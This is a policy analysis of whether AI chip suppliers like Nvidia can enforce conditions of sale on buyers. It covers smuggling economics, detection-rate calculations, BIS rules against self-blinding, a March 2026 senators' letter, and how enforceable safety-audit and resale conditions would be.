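The condition could even do harm. Developers that ran the tests would release their models later than rivals that skipped them. If politicians accepted the announcement in place of a law, they would give up a rule that investigators with legal powers could have enforced.

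Jensen Huang's remark that he would cut off an irresponsible developer fits this pattern so far, because he made it in public, did not define the offence and lost no known sale over it. Nvidia's conditions on China fit the pattern badly. Nvidia would not confirm its 51% rule for cloud companies, so it got little public credit for the rule, which also threatened its sales. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business" as foreign cloud companies scrambled to adjust.

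The US government's rule on remote access may cost Nvidia far more. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Faisal. Nvidia accepted these expensive conditions under government pressure, and no supplier is known to have given up a large sale over a safety condition of its own.

### When a buyer would comply

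A buyer that cares only about money complies when

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from breaking the condition

so the detection rate a supplier needs is

detection rate needed = gain ÷ loss if caught

"Detection" here means somebody finds the breach, can prove it and acts on it. If the chance of that is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter the buyer. If the buyer gains more from the breach than they lose when caught, even certain detection would not deter them.

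Smuggling is the easiest breach to price. In July 2025 DIGITIMES reported that servers with eight B200 chips sold in China for $420,000 to $490,000, a 50% markup. By June 2026 a DGX B300, a newer eight-chip server, cost more than $1.1 million in China and about $400,000 in the United States, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, which draws on the Financial Times' interviews with traders. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the asking price for B300 servers reached $3.4 million, or five to six times the American price.

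A neocloud that bought ten DGX B300s and secretly sold them in China would gain about $7 million at the June prices, or about $28 million at the highest November price, before shipping, bribes and other costs.

The size of the loss has to be assumed. If the neocloud expects to buy 500 more servers over the next few years at a profit of $100,000 each, losing its supply would cost it $50 million. A front company set up for one purchase would not face this loss, because it has no future supply to lose. Where smuggling is a crime, if the neocloud's owner would face five years in prison and would pay $10 million to avoid each year, that adds another $50 million.

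| Who sells the servers to China | Gain | Detection rate needed if the only sanction is lost supply | Detection rate needed with prison added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established neocloud, 10 servers, June price | $7m | 14% | 7% |
| Established neocloud, 10 servers, highest November price | $28m | 56% | 28% |
| Established neocloud, 100 servers, June price | $70m | No rate is enough | 70% |
| Front company, 10 servers, June price | $7m | No rate is enough | 14% |

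A court can also confiscate the proceeds, which a supplier cannot easily do. If the neocloud that sold 100 servers also stood to lose its $70 million, the rate needed would fall from 70% to about 41%.

The threat of losing supply works reasonably well against an established company tempted to cheat a little. It fails against front companies, and against anyone whose gain from a single breach exceeds the value of staying in business. Nobody knows the true detection rate, so nobody can say which rows of the table describe real smugglers. But Ferreira reports that finding a banned chip in Shenzhen only takes asking the right person, which suggests that sellers there have little fear of being caught.

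Companies with more to lose behave more cautiously. Industry sources told The Standard (*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*) that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. These companies still want the computing power, and they can get it by using machines that someone else owns.

Enforcement can also raise the profit from smuggling. The same sources said in April 2026 that a crackdown on smuggling had helped to nearly double the price of a B300 server, to about $1 million. Each smuggler who quits therefore makes the trade more profitable for those who remain. The higher price also suggests that the crackdown is making smuggling harder, because competition between smugglers would have pushed the price down if chips were getting through easily.

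### The gain from skipping safety tests

A developer that breaks a safety condition doesn't collect a smuggler's premium. It saves the cost of the tests and releases its model sooner.

Suppose the tests cost $10 million and delay a model by a month, which costs the developer another $200 million in profit. Skipping them would then save $210 million. If the penalty for being caught were a year without new chips, and that would cost the developer $5 billion, it would comply as long as the chance of being caught was above about 4%. A supplier might well detect violations that often, since people at a large developer would know whether the tests had taken place, and one of them might talk.

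These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the supplier would carry out its threat. If the developer thinks the supplier would act on only one proven breach in five, a breach would have to be discovered 21% of the time for the threat to deter it. A developer that is one of the supplier's biggest customers has good reason to doubt that the supplier would act.

Some buyers will obey a condition that nobody checks. Large companies have lawyers who read contracts and employees who dislike breaking promises. Buyers also respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, so a supplier could bluff for a while. The bluff would fail once somebody openly broke the condition without consequences, as seems to have happened with Nvidia's ban on using GeForce drivers in data centres.

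### Why a supplier may prefer not to look

Monitoring costs money, and it can also leave a supplier worse off. A supplier that finds a breach must either refuse to sell to the customer or let everyone see that it doesn't enforce its condition, and it can avoid that choice by not monitoring.

Nvidia has also put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds, which are among its customers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. If Nvidia cut off a neocloud whose debts or rentals it had guaranteed, it could lose the sale and then have to pay on the guarantee.

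Under export controls, what a seller knows about a customer creates legal duties. BIS explains these duties in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its guidance for exporters on knowing their customers. Sellers should look for "red flags", unusual circumstances suggesting that the goods may be going to a forbidden user, use or destination. One example is a customer with little business background, and another is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

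A seller can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it unless there is a red flag, which the seller must investigate. A seller that can't explain the red flag and ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of the violation. BIS adds that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a
 suspicion held by a salesperson in an overseas office could create a legal problem for the whole company.

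Two hypothetical suppliers show how this could discourage monitoring. One installs tracking software and finds that 500 of a customer's chips have never reported. That may be a red flag, so the supplier has to spend time and money finding an explanation or stop selling. The other sells the same chips to the same customer without tracking software. It has no missing reports to explain and can keep selling if nothing else looks odd.

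### BIS's rule against self-blinding

BIS tries to close this gap with the instruction "Do not self-blind". A company must not cut off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for example by having its salespeople ask customers not to mention what the goods are for. Deliberately avoiding bad news does not protect a company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty. A company can also blind itself by failing to set up a way for employees' suspicions to reach senior managers.

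This rule mainly protects information the company already receives. A supplier would clearly be in trouble if it deleted its resellers' customer lists, but it would have a better defence if it had never asked for them, because BIS does not tell every exporter to set up new ways of gathering information.

That defence has become weaker for AI chips. In the January 2026 text of the guidance, BIS treats uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user as a red flag, particularly for products whose sellers would typically know, such as advanced computing items. A supplier that sells thousands of accelerators to a distributor without knowing who will get them therefore has a red flag to investigate before it ships. A request to repair or upgrade a chip can also be a red flag if the owner may have obtained the chip without a required licence.

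In one of its red flags, BIS tells cloud companies that help certain foreign customers train the most powerful AI models to ask whether the customer plans to export the model. BIS assigned this check to the cloud company, which has the contract with the customer, rather than to the chip supplier.

None of this applies to a voluntary safety condition. A supplier that ignored signs of untested training runs would break no export rule, and finding out about them might be legally riskier than not knowing. If the supplier knew that a developer had skipped the tests, kept selling to it, and the model then caused serious harm, victims could argue that the supplier shared the blame. That claim might well fail, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against collecting the information. The legal risk of not knowing would come mostly from what the supplier had announced, because investors might sue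 if it said it checked its customers and didn't.

An independent auditor could keep customers' secrets from the supplier, but the supplier would need to word the contract carefully. BIS might regard the contract as self-blinding if it stopped the auditor from telling the supplier about signs of smuggling.

Nvidia's recent conduct fits poorly with the incentive to stay ignorant. It now requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence and reportedly asks neoclouds for lists of their customers. Both measures will give it more red flags to investigate, and Huang told the Senate that a global team at Nvidia works every day to identify them. But Nvidia made these changes under heavy political pressure, and export law already gave it a reason to look. A safety condition would come with no such pressure or legal reason unless a government or the public supplied it.

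### The senators' letter of March 2026

On March 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, applied the rule on self-blinding to Nvidia in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wrote that Nvidia's duty to check its customers "cannot be waived or outsourced" and that avoiding bad information would weaken its position in an enforcement case.

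The senators were responding to the Super Micro charges, announced a few days earlier, and to Huang's claims in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that customers "monitor themselves very carefully". They argued that public warnings already contradicted him. Singapore was investigating possible diversion, Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen by more than 3,000% in a year, and the press had reported on the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives.

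The Singapore investigation is the senators' best example, because it concerned false statements about who would use Nvidia servers. The engineers are a poor example, because renting chips in Malaysia was legal at the time. The rise in imports justified questions, but Malaysia was also building a large data-centre industry.

The letter does not show that Nvidia chose not to check. The Super Micro defendants allegedly deceived people who did check. Failing to detect a fraud is different from choosing not to check, though a company that ignored enough warnings could be at fault for both. No agency or court is known to have found that Nvidia broke the rule.

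The senators asked Lutnick to do three things:

- Pause and review the licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and renew none until BIS had verified the end users in person.
- Require "binding, independently auditable end-user commitments" for future sales to those intermediaries, with automatic loss of the licence after a verified breach.
- Find out whether Nvidia's statements about diversion had misled officials.

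A supplier could model a safety condition on the second request. An independent audit would make violations more likely to be detected, and an automatic penalty would reduce doubt about whether the supplier would act. Nvidia would find it easier to cut off a large customer if their contract required it, though the companies could still agree to change the contract.

In June, Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee, asking whether the audit committee had reviewed how Nvidia monitors its products after sale and whether it had used outside auditors. Her letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, quoted Nvidia's own warning to investors that violations could bring "criminal sanctions against us, our officers, or our employees". The same formula applies to suppliers as to buyers, and the threat of prosecution raises a supplier's loss from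 selling to a smuggler, but there is no comparable threat for selling to a careless developer.

### Watching only the largest developers

A supplier that is mainly worried about frontier models doesn't need to see every customer. Few companies can afford to train one, and those companies are well known in the industry. They announce their models, and hundreds of their employees know how the training went. The customers a supplier can't see are mostly smaller ones, so its limited view may matter least for the companies that pose the greatest risk.

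A condition on large training runs is more promising than the smuggling cases suggest, because a frontier developer has to sell its model to the public, whereas a smuggler wants to stay unknown. Breaches would sometimes come to light without any monitoring of chips, which is a good reply to the argument that such conditions are easy to announce but hard to enforce.

But a well-known developer that Nvidia refuses to supply can rent chips from someone else. A 90-day run on 14,000 Blackwell chips takes about 30 million chip-hours. Faisal gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, well above the $2 assumed for the monitoring budget. At $7.19, the run would cost about $217 million, while buying the chips at $40,000 each would cost $560 million. For a single run, the developer could save money by renting.

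Renting would also weaken the threat of losing new chips. In the earlier example, the developer gains $210 million by skipping the tests, and losing new chips would cost it $5 billion. If renting reduced that loss to $500 million, the detection rate needed to deter the developer would rise from about 4% to 42%. If the developer also believed that the supplier would act on only one detected breach in five, no detection rate would be enough.

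To prevent this, the supplier would have to tell cloud companies not to serve the developer, and be ready to stop supplying those that did. The sellers' ban on Chinese tenants suggests that cloud companies would take such an order seriously. A single famous developer is also much easier to recognise than every company with a Chinese parent, unless it rents through a front company. But the developer may already have long contracts for chips that are installed and paid for, and the supplier has little control over those. The developer could also switch to chips that Google or Amazon design, which Nvidia cannot withhold.

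Nvidia's reliance on large buyers also weakens enforcement. Its sales increasingly depend on a handful of customers, some of which may buy less in future, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*. Nvidia could easily spot a breach among so few customers, but refusing to supply one of them would be very expensive. A threat to cut off supply would be most believable against a mid-sized developer, which Nvidia can identify and afford to lose.

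### Conditions a supplier can check on paper

A supplier could choose conditions that don't depend on what the chips do. It could require every developer that buys more than 10,000 chips to publish a safety policy stating which dangerous abilities it tests for and what results would make it stop. The supplier could check this by reading the developer's website. It would almost certainly discover a breach, so even a mild penalty would deter one.

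A developer can publish a good policy and ignore it, or write one so vague that nothing would violate it. The supplier could deal with vagueness by listing what the policy must cover, but it couldn't tell from the website whether the developer followed the policy. Requiring a published policy would still have a modest benefit for very little effort, because employees, journalists and regulators could compare the developer's conduct with a written promise.

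An outside audit before delivery would go further. Auditors would visit the developer, examine how it tests its models and interview staff, and the supplier would ship the chips only if the auditors were satisfied. The supplier would be using its power while the buyer still needs its approval, which is when that power has worked best against smugglers.

The audit comes before the training. A developer may use the chips for five years on models that nobody has designed yet, and auditors can't test those models in advance. Regular orders would help, because a developer at the frontier keeps buying new chips. Each large delivery could require a new audit, in which auditors would check how the developer had used the previous delivery. A developer that stopped buying would avoid further audits, but its old chips would gradually fall behind newer ones.

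If a neocloud buys the chips, an audit of the neocloud shows little about the safety of its tenants' models. The supplier could instead require the neocloud to rent more than a set number of chips only to developers with a valid audit certificate. The neocloud could check a certificate without inspecting anyone's work, and the supplier could compare a sample of the neocloud's large rentals with the auditors' list of certified developers. The supplier would no longer need to know what each chip was computing, but it would still need to know who was renting it, and developers could hide that by splitting their rentals among several clouds or using a front company.

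### Using the shortage of chips

When chips are scarce, a refused buyer can't simply order elsewhere. Nvidia decides which neoclouds get its chips first, and Faisal notes that this determines which grow and which stall. According to Faisal's account of The Information's reporting, Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. If so, a supplier could try to add a similar right for breach of a safety condition, though recovering chips from an unfinished building is probably much easier than removing them from one in use.

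Scarcity also makes the supplier's threat more believable. If another buyer is waiting for the same chips, the supplier loses little by refusing the first buyer. That would partly offset its reluctance to lose a large customer.

A chip shortage increases what a buyer loses if it is caught breaking a condition of sale, but not its chance of being caught. A buyer that believes it will never be caught therefore has no more reason to comply when chips are scarce than when they are plentiful. A shortage can also make breaking a resale ban more profitable, because scarce chips sell for more on the second-hand market.

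A supplier also can't count on a shortage to last. Within days of the November rule, owners were offering thousands of B300s for resale, and rental prices were falling. A developer that had lost its supply from Nvidia could have found chips in those markets. If supply caught up with demand more generally, a supplier's refusal to sell would hurt the buyer less and the supplier more.

### Which conditions a supplier could enforce

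The ratings in the table are judgements. They assume a supplier that wants to enforce its conditions, and today's technology and law.

| Condition | Fact the supplier needs | Who can see it | Likely sanction | How enforceable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety policy | Whether the policy exists and covers the required points | Anyone | Supplier holds back the next order | High, but a developer can publish a policy without following it |
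| Pass an outside audit before delivery | The developer's safety practices when it orders | The auditor | Supplier refuses to deliver | High for developers that buy chips, medium for those that rent |
| No resale without approval | Who holds each chip | The holder, and inspectors with the seller's list of serial numbers | Lost supply, or a lawsuit against the first buyer | Medium for established companies, low for front companies |
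| No rental to unnamed users | Who each tenant is | The cloud company | The cloud company loses supply | Medium, but low if the tenant is a front or a reseller |
| No large training run without safety tests | The size of the run and the test results | The developer and its evaluator, and the cloud company for size | Lost supply | Medium for well-known developers, low for a run split among several clouds |
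| No removal of a model's safeguards | How fine-tuning changed the model | The model's developer, if it keeps the model on its own servers | The developer closes the user's account | Very low for a chip supplier |
| No use in cyberattacks | What a user's requests are for | Sometimes the company that runs the model | A closed account, or prosecution | Very low for a chip supplier |
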